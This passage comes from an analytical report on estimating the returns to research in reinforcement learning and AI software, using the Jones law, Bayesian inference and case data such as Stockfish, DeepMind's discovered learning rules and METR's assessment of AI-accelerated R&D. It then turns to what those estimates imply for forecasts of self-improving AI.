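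The same check on the United States economy gave p = 0.13, even with 66 years of data. The number of researchers may well drive productivity, but these data alone do not show that it does. The check is impossible for reinforcement learning because the output is a single growth rate for the whole period. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on the choice of input measure and that they have too little data to choose the measure in a more principled way.

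When output has only one growth rate, any change in research productivity has to come from the input count. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues criticize Bloom and colleagues for a related weakness in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. For computer chips, Bloom and colleagues defined a constant flow of ideas as one that produces constant percentage growth. The number of transistors on a chip grew by a steady 35% a year from 1971 to 2014 while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so by this definition productivity per researcher fell 18-fold. Guzey and colleagues calculate that productivity rose about 64,000-fold if an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors.

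The objection is weaker for sample efficiency, where a percentage gain has a clear meaning. But the estimated returns still depend on how research input is counted. If the true input doubled every 12 months instead of every 18, the estimate would be a third lower, and we couldn't detect the error from the efficiency data.

### When a computer does the research

In one published case, a computer did much of the searching for a better algorithm, and the amount of computing power is known. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, describe a system from Google DeepMind that discovers learning rules for reinforcement learning. People wrote DQN's learning rule, which is based on the Bellman equation. In the new system, a separate neural network, the meta-network, determines how an agent should change its policy and predictions. The discovery process works as follows:

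1. The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first learning rule is random too.
2. Many agents, each in its own environment, learn with the current rule.
3. The system measures how well the agents do and calculates which changes to the meta-network would have helped them do better.
4. It makes those changes and repeats the process.

Oh and colleagues used the 57 standard Atari games to discover a rule for training agents, called Disco57. For a second rule, Disco103, they added the Procgen games and DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks. Either rule can then train new agents in environments that weren't used to discover it.

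| | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Cores of Google's TPUv3 chips | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Duration | 64 hours | 60 hours |
| Core-hours | 65,500 | 122,900 |

These figures come from a reader's summary, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), which also gives the Atari result. Agents trained with Disco57 reached an interquartile mean of 13.86, where human play is 1, and outperformed earlier rules designed by people. Part of that score may come from the rule being tuned to Atari, because the discovery process used the same 57 games. Oh and colleagues report that the rules matched or beat the best existing methods on other benchmarks.

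According to *GREMLIN* (2026), which applies the same discovery procedure on a smaller scale, Disco57 reached its best form after about 600 million steps of experience per game, or 34.2 billion in total. The per-game figure is three times the usual Atari budget if a step is one frame, and twelve times if it is an agent step of four frames.

Measuring the returns to research requires comparing a change in efficiency with a change in input. One discovery run provides only one value of each, so dividing its gain by its computing power does not give the returns. The usual growth equation, the Jones law of motion, has three unknown constants, and Erdil and colleagues calculate that identifying them takes efficiency values from at least four dates.

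Neither Disco103 nor *GREMLIN* provides a clean second point. Disco103 used 1.9 times as many core-hours as Disco57, but it also learned from more varied environments, so computing power was not the only difference. *GREMLIN*'s discovery run took 224.8 million steps, about 150 times fewer than Disco57's, but its agents learned from short lists of numbers instead of images, and each trained for at most a million steps instead of up to 200 million. The output is also in the wrong unit, since an interquartile mean of 13.86 does not show how many samples an agent needs to reach a fixed score.

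The core-hours also leave out the work of the nine people who designed the system and any earlier runs that failed. A better experiment would run the same discovery process at several computing budgets and measure how many samples each resulting rule needs to reach the same score. Even that would measure the returns to only one search method, whereas in the long run researchers also improve their search methods and the easiest discoveries run out.

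### AI labour

A headcount is a reasonable measure of research labour only when people do nearly all the work. They did from 2015 to 2019, the years the reinforcement learning estimate covers. At the leading AI companies, each researcher now directs AI agents that write code and run experiments, so a headcount is no longer a reasonable measure there.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. That comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, none of which appears in a count of staff or authors.

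Leaving out AI's contribution can greatly understate the growth in research input. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and AI adds the equivalent of 10 more. A few years later, it has 200 researchers and AI adds the equivalent of another 200. The headcount has doubled, but total labour has grown from 110 to 400, or 1.9 doublings. An estimate based on headcount would therefore make the returns look almost twice as high as they are. A count of papers could instead overstate the growth, because AI makes papers quicker to write whether or not they contain more research.

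Adding AI spending to wages does not give a reliable measure of research input. List prices are what customers pay, while OpenAI's own cost is the computing power and whatever else it could have done with it. If prices fall, the same spending buys more work each year. Median use per researcher is also a poor guide to the total if a few researchers use far more than the rest. The hardest step is converting AI use into an equivalent amount of human work, because an agent that makes ten failed attempts costs more than one that succeeds the first time, but contributes no more.

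AI labour also makes it harder to separate inputs from outputs. OpenAI lists research experiments and lines of changed code among its outputs. An estimate of returns treats experiments as an input, and more code is progress only if the resulting algorithms are better. If agents run twice as many experiments without discovering more, research productivity has fallen.

### What laboratories withhold

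The companies with the most AI labour have the data to measure it, but outsiders see little of that data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got unusual access to Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small METR team spent 11 weeks assessing the company. The team studied staffing data, computing power used for training, employee surveys and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

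Outsiders cannot reproduce that calculation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, because a method that speeds up research at one company could do the same at another. The redactions are meant to prevent such spillovers, which also make research input hard to count.

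Forecasters get a conclusion without the series behind it. They cannot infer the returns to research from a doubled pace of progress unless they also know how much staff, computing power and AI labour increased. They also cannot try other assumptions, which greatly affect the estimate. Lorica reports that the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4-fold when the analysis included models from other companies. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it would not have settled the matter, but other researchers could have tested those interpretations.

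Even a summary can lose important information. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The public version described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a 1.97-fold speed-up. Readers of the public version could not tell whether the speed-up was 1.2-fold (about a quarter of a doubling) or 1.97-fold (almost a full doubling). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of mid-July may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

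Laboratories could release useful input data without revealing how many people or chips they have. Estimates of returns need only growth rates, so a laboratory could publish monthly indexes, starting at 100, of its staff, computing power for experiments and AI use. Competitors would still learn how fast each input was growing, which a laboratory may also want to keep secret.

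## Estimating the returns to research from little data

To estimate returns to research, researchers need an equation that connects the growth of efficiency with the growth of research input. Most studies use one that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for the productivity of a whole economy. Erdil and colleagues write this equation, the Jones law of motion, as

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

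A is sample efficiency at a chosen threshold. I is research input, such as the number of authors. The left-hand side is the growth rate of efficiency, which is 0.76 a year if efficiency doubles every 11 months.

On the right-hand side, θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent β describes how much harder further gains become as efficiency rises. If β is 1, a team of fixed size improves efficiency at half the percentage rate once efficiency has doubled. If β is 0, past progress doesn't affect that rate. The exponent λ describes how the pace changes with the number of researchers working at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. If λ is 0.5, doubling it raises the pace by only 41%, for example because some researchers duplicate each other's work.

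Under this law, if β is above zero, a team of fixed size keeps improving efficiency, but at a declining percentage rate. If β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount of efficiency every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Exponential progress therefore requires a growing research effort whenever β is above zero.

The law suits cases where exponential growth in research eventually leads to exponential growth in efficiency. Sample efficiency can only follow this pattern for a while.

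### From two growth rates to r

Suppose that efficiency grows at a constant rate g_A and research input at a constant rate g_I. The left-hand side of the law is then constant, so the right-hand side must be constant too, and so must its logarithm:

ln θ − β · ln A + λ · ln I = constant

Each year, ln A rises by g_A and ln I rises by g_I. The sum can stay the same only if β · g_A = λ · g_I, which gives

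r = λ / β = g_A / g_I

This ratio, r, is the returns to research. If r is 2, each doubling of research input yields two doublings of efficiency in the long run.

The same r can come from a large λ and a large β or from small values of both, but progress responds differently in the two cases when research input changes suddenly. Suppose that r is 1.66, that input grows by 0.46 a year, and that it then jumps by an extra 10%. If λ is 1, progress immediately becomes 10% faster, and half of the extra speed is gone after 1.5 years. If λ is 0.5, progress becomes only 5% faster, and half of the extra speed is gone after three years. In both cases, efficiency ends up about 17% higher than it would have been without the jump.

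The half-life in this example is ln 2 / (λ · g_I). The same formula applies to a field that starts out progressing slightly faster or slower than its steady rate. When λ is small, the field takes a long time to reach its steady rate, and until then the ratio of growth rates does not equal r.

### Why four dates are the minimum

Solving the Jones law for the period between two dates, t₁ and t₂, gives

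A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β = β · θ · ∫ I(t)^λ dt

where the integral adds up the research effort between the dates. If a researcher knows the research input throughout and the efficiency on both dates, only θ, β and λ are unknown. One period gives one equation, and three unknowns need three equations. Three consecutive periods have four endpoints, so the calculation needs at least four dated values of A. It needs still more if progress is partly random, because the size of the random variation is another unknown.

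Erdil and colleagues compare four methods, which differ mainly in how much data they need.

| Method | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of growth rates | Average growth of efficiency and input | Assumes that both have grown steadily |
| Linear regression | Many measurements at short intervals | Efficiency must rise in every interval |
| Maximum likelihood | Many measurements and a model of random variation | The answer depends on that model |
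| Bayesian inference | As little as one growth rate, plus prior assumptions | The answer depends on those assumptions |

Linear regression takes the logarithm of the whole law, so that the unknowns become the coefficients of a straight-line relationship:

ln(growth rate of A) ≈ ln θ − β · ln A + λ · ln I + noise

Estimation using the logarithm of efficiency growth fails when efficiency stands still or falls, because zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. United States productivity, for example, fell between 1976 and 1983. The record for sample efficiency cannot fall, but it often stays level for months, which causes the same problem.

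Maximum likelihood avoids this by including luck in the law and choosing the values of θ, β and λ that make the observed data most probable. The modeler then has to decide how luck works. It might affect each unit of research separately, or make all research at a given time more or less productive. This choice substantially changes the estimates of λ, β and r.

### When input and output rise together

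Even a long series may contain little information. If efficiency and research input both grow at constant rates, every year gives the same equation, β · g_A = λ · g_I. More years of data make the estimate of r more certain but do not help separate λ from β. A regression can separate them only if research input sometimes speeds up or slows down while efficiency does not.

The data on United States productivity come close to this worst case. Bloom and colleagues' series has 67 yearly values, from 1948 to 2014, and the correlation between productivity and research input is 0.974. As a rule of thumb, a correlation of ρ reduces the effective number of observations for estimating the two exponents separately to

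n · (1 − ρ²) = 67 × (1 − 0.974²) ≈ 3

Erdil and colleagues fitted the law to these data by maximum likelihood and estimated β at 5.4 and λ at 1.3, with standard errors of about 2.5 and 0.8. They estimated r at 0.245, close to the 0.27 from dividing productivity growth of 1.41% a year by input growth of 5.15%.

They also refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data. In six of the fits, λ was negative, which would mean that more research slows progress. The standard error of r across all 100 fits was 17.4, about 70 times the estimate. When they dropped the six implausible fits, the standard error fell to 0.056. The data therefore determine r quite precisely only if we already assume that research drives productivity.

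### Stockfish, a well-measured case

The chess program Stockfish has much better data. Its developers publish how many Elo points each new version gains. Because more computing power also raises the rating, Erdil and colleagues could convert a gain of ΔE points into a gain in efficiency:

efficiency gain = e^(ΔE / 143)

An improvement of 100 points is equivalent to about a doubling of computing power. This conversion produced the 255 data points on efficiency. The research input, daily tests, varied more independently of efficiency than research did in the United States data.

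| | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 |
| r | 0.825 | 0.15 |

Here the data determine all three quantities reasonably well. Erdil and colleagues also fitted the law to the first 80% of the data and used it to predict the rest. A version in which testing affects progress made the remaining data about 16 times as probable as a version in which it does not, which is a modest advantage for such a long series.

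Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an estimate of 2.4 for r, almost three times the fitted value of 0.825.

The fitted values suggest that the growth rates did not have time to settle at the ratio that equals r. With an r of 0.825 and input growth of 23%, steady progress would be about 19% a year, so Stockfish was improving almost three times as fast as it could in the long run. Early improvements may have been easy to find, and efficiency jumped in 2020 when the developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. Because λ is low, such a gap takes about eight years to halve, which is most of the period covered by the data.

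The estimate of r, 0.825, is a little more than one standard error below 1, so the data do not rule out a value above 1. The ratio of 2.4 would have made it seem settled whether r exceeds 1.

### The estimate for reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning, Erdil and colleagues had only Dorner's 11-month doubling time for efficiency from 2015 to 2019 and the growth in the number of authors, which give a ratio of 1.66. They could not use maximum likelihood because estimating its three unknowns requires efficiency growth rates from at least three periods, and they had only one.

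They used Bayesian inference instead. This method starts with a prior, a probability distribution describing what someone considers plausible before seeing the data. It then gives more weight to the values that predict the data well, and the resulting distribution is called the posterior.

They chose a half-Cauchy prior for both λ and β, which allows only positive values and has a long tail. Its median is 1, and 90% of its probability lies between 0.08 and 12.7. They used the same distribution for the amount of random variation and, with a small adjustment, for the overall pace. Since r is λ divided by β, these choices also imply a prior for r, with a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.027 to 37.5.

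| | Median before the data | 90% interval | Median after the data | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β | 1 | 0.08–12.7 | 1.02 | 0.21–3.91 |
| λ | 1 | 0.08–12.7 | 1.48 | 0.27–6.65 |
| r | 1 | 0.027–37.5 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |

The middle half of the posterior for r runs from 1.10 to 2.01, so the probability that r is above 1 is a little over three quarters.

### How one data point can narrow the range

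The update reduced the ratio between the top and bottom of the 90% interval for r from about 1,400 to eight. A single observation can narrow the interval this much because most of the original range implies improvements far from the one observed. The number of authors doubled about 2.6 times between 2015 and 2019. If r were 10 and growth were steady, sample efficiency would have doubled 26 times, improving by a factor of tens of millions. If r were 0.1, it would have improved by about 20%. It improved about 21-fold, which under steady growth requires r to be near 1.66.

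Other values of r remain possible because growth may not have been steady. At the median λ of 1.48, a departure from the steady rate has a half-life of about a year, so the ratio of growth rates would come close to r within four years. At the bottom of the interval for λ, 0.27, the half-life is almost six years, and the ratio could be as misleading as it is for Stockfish. The data don't show which case applies.

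The median of 1.58 is close to the ratio of 1.66 but does not independently confirm it, because Erdil and colleagues chose a prior under which efficiency and input both typically grow exponentially, and r equals the ratio when they do. They chose this prior because they had observed such growth in many fields. They warn that the time scale they chose for the prior has a considerable effect on the estimate. With only one data point, if progress is slower than the prior predicts, the method tends to attribute this partly to diminishing returns, which lowers r.

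They applied the same method to three other kinds of software.

| Field | Ratio of growth rates | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

All four medians are above 1, but Epoch AI gives more weight to the Stockfish estimate, which is below 1, because the Stockfish data are much better.

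### Why nobody can test the fit

Choosing the model's parameters uses all the data, so none are left to test it. A λ of 1 with a β of 0.6 fits the growth rate perfectly, and so does a λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.3. A λ of 0, which would mean that the number of researchers has no effect, can also fit if θ has the right value. The 90% interval from 0.46 to 3.67 covers uncertainty about the parameters, but not possible errors in the Jones law or the two growth rates.

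The λ estimate of 1.48 is a reason for doubt, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.8 times as fast. That is hard to believe if researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, published by Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) call such values unrealistic, but they hope that r is more reliable than either exponent. This is reasonable if growth was steady, because then only the ratio of the exponents matters.

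The Atari record suggests that it was not, because progress at DQN's score was much slower after October 2017 than before. If the number of authors kept growing, the field seems to have begun above its steady rate, as Stockfish apparently did, and the true r would be below 1.66. This evidence is weak, because a few records can bunch together by chance. A better estimate could start by comparing the dated records with yearly author counts, instead of reducing both to averages.

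### What a different threshold does to r

The 11-month doubling time applies only to DQN's score on Atari. Erdil and colleagues did not calculate r for Dorner's other Atari thresholds. The number of authors doubled about every 18.3 months (a growth rate of 0.46 a year), so r for each threshold is 18.3 divided by the doubling time of sample efficiency in months. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for the other fits to Dorner's data (records only, and continuous time with two end dates).

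| Score to match | Doubling time | Growth of efficiency per year | r | r with other fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double DQN | 10 months | 0.83 | 1.8 | 1.4–2.8 |
| DQN | 11 months | 0.76 | 1.66 | 1.5–2.2 |
| Dueling DQN | 15 months | 0.55 | 1.2 | 1.1–1.3 |
| C51 | 18 months | 0.46 | 1.0 | 0.4–15 |

Changing only the score that an agent has to reach, a choice that seems minor, moves r from 1.8 to 1.0. Every row has the same research input, field and games, and most of the same papers. The range for C51 is so wide because its record changed only once.

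Erdil and colleagues' posterior does not include this uncertainty, because they entered 11 months as the growth rate. If they had entered 18 months, the median of r would probably have been close to 1 or slightly below, and the probability that r exceeds 1 would have dropped from over three quarters to about half.

Errors in the input count also affect r. If research input doubled every 12 months instead of every 18, r at C51's score would fall to 0.7. A careful analyst should therefore report r for several thresholds and several input counts. An analyst who reports only one combination should explain why someone interested in that score would also care about the group of researchers counted.

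Updating the estimate with newer doubling times, such as the 16 months for simulated dogs and humanoids between 2023 and 2026, would make it meaningless, because the author count covers 2015 to 2019. Research input may have grown at a different rate since then, and AI systems now do part of the work.

### Sample efficiency in the self-improvement model

The Jones law also shows where the threshold of r = 1 comes from. In Epoch AI's self-improvement model, AI systems do all the research, so research input is I = c · A, where A is the research they can do per unit of computing power and c is the stock of computers. Substituting this into the law gives

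(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · c^λ · A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, then r is above 1, the exponent of A is positive, and each improvement makes the next one come faster.

The substitution only works if A measures how efficiently a finished AI system uses compute to do research, which sample efficiency does not measure. Rainbow reached DQN's score with far fewer frames, so sample efficiency doubled almost five times. But the two agents' networks are about the same size, so a trained Rainbow uses roughly as much compute per move as a trained DQN.

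A small extension of the model shows how this affects the threshold. Suppose that each doubling of sample efficiency comes with k doublings in the research that AI systems can do per unit of computing power. Research input is then proportional to A^k, and the exponent in the equation becomes k · λ − β. Progress speeds up only if

k · r > 1

If k is 0.5, r has to be above 2, so even the 1.66 for reinforcement learning would not be enough. If k is 0, as the comparison of DQN and Rainbow suggests, no value of r is high enough. If gains in sample efficiency come from larger networks, which take more compute to run, k could be negative.

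*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) includes a similar exponent. In its model, r is η · λ/β rather than λ/β, where η is the percentage gain in research output per unit of computing power from a 1% improvement in the underlying technology. Estimating η requires data on how efficiently AI systems perform a fixed set of tasks.

There could be an indirect connection, because an AI researcher that learns more from each experiment needs fewer experiments, which would save computing power. But Dorner's data cover agents that play games and move simulated bodies, and contain no information about this kind of learning. The estimate for reinforcement learning is therefore best read as another example of returns in a software field, alongside chess programs and logic solvers.

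### The 2025 re-estimate

Ho and Whitfill repeated the Bayesian analysis with papers instead of authors as the research input. They again covered reinforcement learning and computer vision, and added language models.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&amp;D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report three central estimates ranging from 1.2 to 1.9. Language models had the highest, so the estimate for reinforcement learning is above 1 and no higher than 1.9. The earlier median of 1.58 is also within the range. However, both results rely on the Jones law, the Bayesian method and a single growth rate to summarize years of progress. Their agreement therefore shows only that the choice between counting authors and counting papers makes little difference. The uncertainty is also large, and the range of estimates extends below 1.

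Ho and Whitfill then tried a second approach for language models, in which they measured research input inside one company, OpenAI, from 2022 to 2025. Input combines computing power, K, and staff, L. If software progress is steady, and if doubling both staff and computing power doubles research input, then

r = g_A / (ε · g_K + (1 − ε) · g_L)

Here ε is the percentage by which research input rises when computing power rises by 1%. To estimate it, they assumed competitive markets, in which ε should equal the share of research spending that goes to computing. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries, which makes the share 59%. Counting only research staff, but including their stock, raised the share to about 75%. They used the average of the two, 0.67.

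| Quantity | Growth rate per year | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of training language models, g_A | 1.1 | 3-fold |
| Computing power, g_K | 1.3 | 3.7-fold |
| Staff, g_L | 0.85 | 2.3-fold |

The combined input grows by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15 a year, so r is 1.1 / 1.15, or about 0.96. By contrast, the paper count for the same kind of AI gave the highest of the three central estimates. The results differ mainly because staff and computing power at a leading company grew very fast. The company also benefits from academic research, where inputs probably grew more slowly. Including that research would make the combined input grow more slowly and raise r.

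The estimate of r changes little with the share of spending that goes to computing, from 0.99 at a share of 59% to 0.93 at 75%. It depends far more on how fast efficiency grows. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho puts the annual gain at about tenfold instead of threefold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. These rates have the following effect on r in the formula above, with the inputs unchanged.

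| Annual gain in efficiency | r |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.6 |
| 3-fold | 0.95 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 |
| 50-fold | 3.4 |

Ho expects that correcting the annual gain from threefold to tenfold will raise estimates of r several-fold. In this formula the correction roughly doubles them, because r depends on the logarithm of the annual gain. Ho is also unsure whether progress was already this fast before developers began to train reasoning models.

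The same article gives a reason to lower the estimates. Gundlach and colleagues found that some methods save more computing power at larger scales, so part of the measured gain comes from larger training runs. Crediting the whole gain to research makes r too high. The same applies to reinforcement learning. If half of the gain in sample efficiency from 2015 to 2019 had come from more updates and other extra computation, better methods would account for only 2.2 of the 4.4 doublings, and the ratio would fall from 1.66 to 0.83.

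Tadepalli estimates the returns to efficiency research in frontier AI at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. This estimate, too, divides the growth rate of efficiency by that of research input. In the model, the growth rate of efficiency contributes the most uncertainty about whether AI progress would become self-sustaining. Knowing it would remove 45% of that uncertainty, compared with 24% for all the model's other inputs together. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten.

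### The case for experiments

Researchers cannot learn much more from these data by using more sophisticated statistics. Ho and Whitfill therefore argue that researchers should next run experiments, controlling the inputs instead of reconstructing them afterwards.

One proposal is to give researchers computing budgets at random and compare how much each group improves the algorithms. In historical data, computing power, staff and efficiency rise together, and promising fields attract more resources. Random assignment removes both problems, because a group's budget no longer depends on the year or on how well its work is going.

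In a hypothetical experiment of this kind, half of the teams get four times as much computing power as the others, and all of them spend a year improving the sample efficiency of the same agent. If the teams with less computing power double its efficiency once and those with more double it twice, then quadrupling computing power doubled the rate of progress, so λ for computing power is about 0.5. If results within each group vary with a standard deviation of one doubling, the experiment needs about 16 teams per group to detect this difference reliably.

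Deep reinforcement learning would be a convenient field for the trial, because a strong agent can learn an Atari game in a few hours on one graphics card. But a one-year trial would mainly measure λ. To estimate β, and therefore r, the teams would have to continue until the easy improvements ran out, or different teams would have to start from agents of different quality. The result would apply only to computing power, and measuring the effect of more researchers would require varying the size of the teams as well.

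Ho and Whitfill also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, researchers can make discoveries with little computing power, so a shortage of it is less likely to hold them back. Another proposal is to measure how much of the progress in language models comes from better training data. Published models differ in both data and algorithms, but an experiment can change one and keep the other fixed. If data were the main source, Ho and Whitfill would consider runaway software progress less likely, although AI systems might also learn to produce better data.

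They do not expect experiments to settle the matter. Testing an algorithm at the scale of the largest models takes as much computing power as training one of them, which only a few companies can afford. Even a good measurement of λ would be of limited use if the Jones law is wrong. The law comes from an economy in which inputs grow by a few percent a year, but in the scenario of interest they grow by orders of magnitude within a few years.

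Machine learning papers report how much a new method improves results, but rarely how many people worked on it, how much computing power their failed attempts used, or what they would have achieved with a different budget. A commenter on a forum copy of Ho and Whitfill's article doubted that experiments would help, because it was hard to imagine useful data that existing machine learning research does not already cover. This objection seems weak for returns to research, given how much relevant data papers leave out.

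The commenter's stronger objection is that it may be more useful to study the tasks AI systems would have to take over and the obstacles to automating them, such as poor generalization, the inability to keep learning on the job, and the amount of data they need. Returns to research determine what happens after automation, so they matter less if these obstacles remain. Progress in sample efficiency is direct evidence about the last obstacle, and using it this way doesn't require a count of researchers or the Jones law.

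## Forecasting from these estimates

Forecasters can extend a trend in sample efficiency, for example to estimate when a robot could learn a task from a week of practice. This doesn't require a count of researchers, and later results can show whether the forecast was right. Forecasters can also put the returns to research, r, into a model of what happens once AI systems do the research themselves. Such a model needs further assumptions about how research works, and these can change the answer as much as r does.

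### Extending a trend

Forecasts depend on the score chosen as the threshold. A tenfold gain takes 3.3 doublings, which at Dorner's main doubling times for Atari means 33 months at Double DQN's score and 60 months at C51's. The slowest fit at C51's score gives almost 12 years. A forecaster should therefore decide which score the application needs before looking at the rates.

Sample efficiency also has a floor, because an agent that starts from nothing needs some experience. If random play reaches a reward once in 1,000 episodes, an agent that explores at random will need about 1,000 episodes before it has anything to learn from. Better exploration lowers the floor but does not remove it. A simple way to include it is

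S(t) = S_min + (S₀ − S_min) · 2^(−t/d)

where S₀ is the number of samples needed today, S_min is the floor, and d is the time in which the excess over the floor halves. The table assumes that an agent needs a million samples today and that d is 12 months.

| Years from now | Samples needed, no floor | Samples needed, floor of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 525,000 |
| 3 | 125,000 | 169,000 |
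| 5 | 31,000 | 80,000 |
| 8 | 3,900 | 54,000 |

With the floor, the measured doubling time rises from 13 months in the first year to 40 months in the sixth. The two columns differ by only 5% after a year, which is less than the noise between training runs. Forecasters therefore cannot estimate the floor from early records and have to assume one. Without a floor, Dorner's trend for Walker Walk pointed to a single sample by early 2027. The floor also depends on what the agent has learned beforehand. Recordings or pretraining can lower it greatly, so forecasters should state whether they allow them.

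Researchers' incentives also change. When more of them wanted to train agents with fewer samples, they retuned old algorithms and quickly found large gains. When researchers lose interest in a task, the best published result can stay the same even though a better agent would be easy to build. Forecasting the best published result therefore requires an assumption about who will work on the task. Forecasting what is feasible avoids this assumption, but the forecast is harder to check.

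### Old forecasts about Atari

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 about when each of two Atari milestones would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it within a year if it chose to. Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, has a 2020 question about the first "weakly general" AI system, and one of its conditions concerns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

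| Forecast | Target | Median | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Beat professional game testers on all Atari games | 8.8 years, or early 2025 | Agent57 passed the human reference on the standard 57 games in March 2020 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Beat human novices on half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play | 6.6 years, or early 2023 | Unclear, because the usual benchmark allows two hours |
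| Metaculus, 2020 | Explore all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play, among other conditions | Fell from the early 2040s to the late 2020s during 2022 | Unclear from the scores of Agent57 and MEME |

The first median forecast was about five years too late. We can infer little about sample efficiency from that error, because the milestone does not limit how much an agent can practice. Agent57 played the game it took longest to learn for the equivalent of 41 years.

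The second milestone is a real test of sample efficiency. Twenty minutes is 72,000 frames or 18,000 agent steps, less than a fifth of the Atari 100k budget. The original Rainbow collected 20,000 steps before it made its first update. In late 2021, EfficientZero's median score passed the human reference after 100,000 steps. If sample efficiency had then doubled every 11 months, an agent would have needed 18,000 steps to do the same by early 2024, but scores measured after two hours of play cannot confirm this.

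The comparison is also inexact in other ways. A novice is easier to beat than the reference human, but early agents had already learned something on the 26 games of Atari 100k. The milestone also rules out game-specific knowledge, which a language model may have gained from reading descriptions of the games.

The Metaculus median covers more than Montezuma's Revenge, because the same system must also pass a Turing test, a test of language understanding and the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam. The 100-hour limit equals 21.6 million frames, about a ninth of the usual full Atari budget. The Agent57 and MEME papers report points on Montezuma's Revenge rather than rooms explored.

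The two sources also differ in how much incentives matter. The AI Impacts milestones need only be feasible, whereas Metaculus requires someone to have built, tested and announced a system. Companies that develop general models have little commercial reason to train them to play Montezuma's Revenge, so the Metaculus condition could stay unmet long after such a system becomes feasible.

### From r to a growth path

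The second use starts from the Jones law, which Epoch AI also uses to model automated research. If research effort is proportional to efficiency, A, each doubling of efficiency takes

2^(β · (1 − r))

times as long as the one before. Erdil and colleagues' median for β was 1.02, and their 90% interval for r in reinforcement learning ran from 0.46 to 3.67. At the bottom of that interval each doubling takes about 1.5 times as long as the last, at the median of 1.58 it takes 0.66 times as long, and at the top 0.15 times.

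These figures are calculated from a measure borrowed from elsewhere. They are not forecasts, because gains in sample efficiency do not add to research effort. They only show how wide a range of outcomes is possible with an interval this wide.

It also shows that r alone does not determine the pace of progress. With β fixed, λ, the response to more researchers, rises with r. At the top of the interval λ would be 3.7, so doubling the number of researchers would make progress 13 times as fast, which is hard to believe. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, instead fixes the response to additional researchers, p. Each doubling then takes 2^(p · (1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. The paper's median value of p is 0.3, so doubling the number of researchers makes progress 23%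 faster.

The table shows both versions, with a first doubling that takes 12 months.

| r | Next doubling, β fixed at 1.02 | Time for five doublings | Next doubling, p fixed at 0.3 | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 1.5 times as long | 148 months | 1.28 times as long | 104 months |
| 1 | The same | 60 months | The same | 60 months |
| 1.58 | 0.66 times | 31 months | 0.93 times | 52 months |
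| 3.67 | 0.15 times | 14 months | 0.86 times | 45 months |

The two versions match on whether progress speeds up but differ widely on how fast. Five doublings take from just over one year to 12 years with β fixed, and from about four to nine years with p fixed. A forecaster who reports only r therefore leaves out information needed to determine the growth path.

When r stays above one, the doubling times also add up to a finite total. If r stays at 1.58 and β is fixed, efficiency would become infinite after three years. The law must therefore fail at some point, just as a trend in sample efficiency must reach its floor. To account for this, Forethought lowers r by a fixed amount with each doubling, so that it reaches zero at an assumed limit to how good software can get. If r starts at 1.2, progress stops accelerating about a sixth of the way to that limit. Forethought places the limit 6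 to 16 factors of ten above the first AI that can fully automate AI research, and says this range involves a fair amount of guesswork.

### When experiments need computing power

So far, researchers have been the only input. But algorithms need testing, and automating research does not add computers. A common way to include both is

I = L^α · K^(1 − α)

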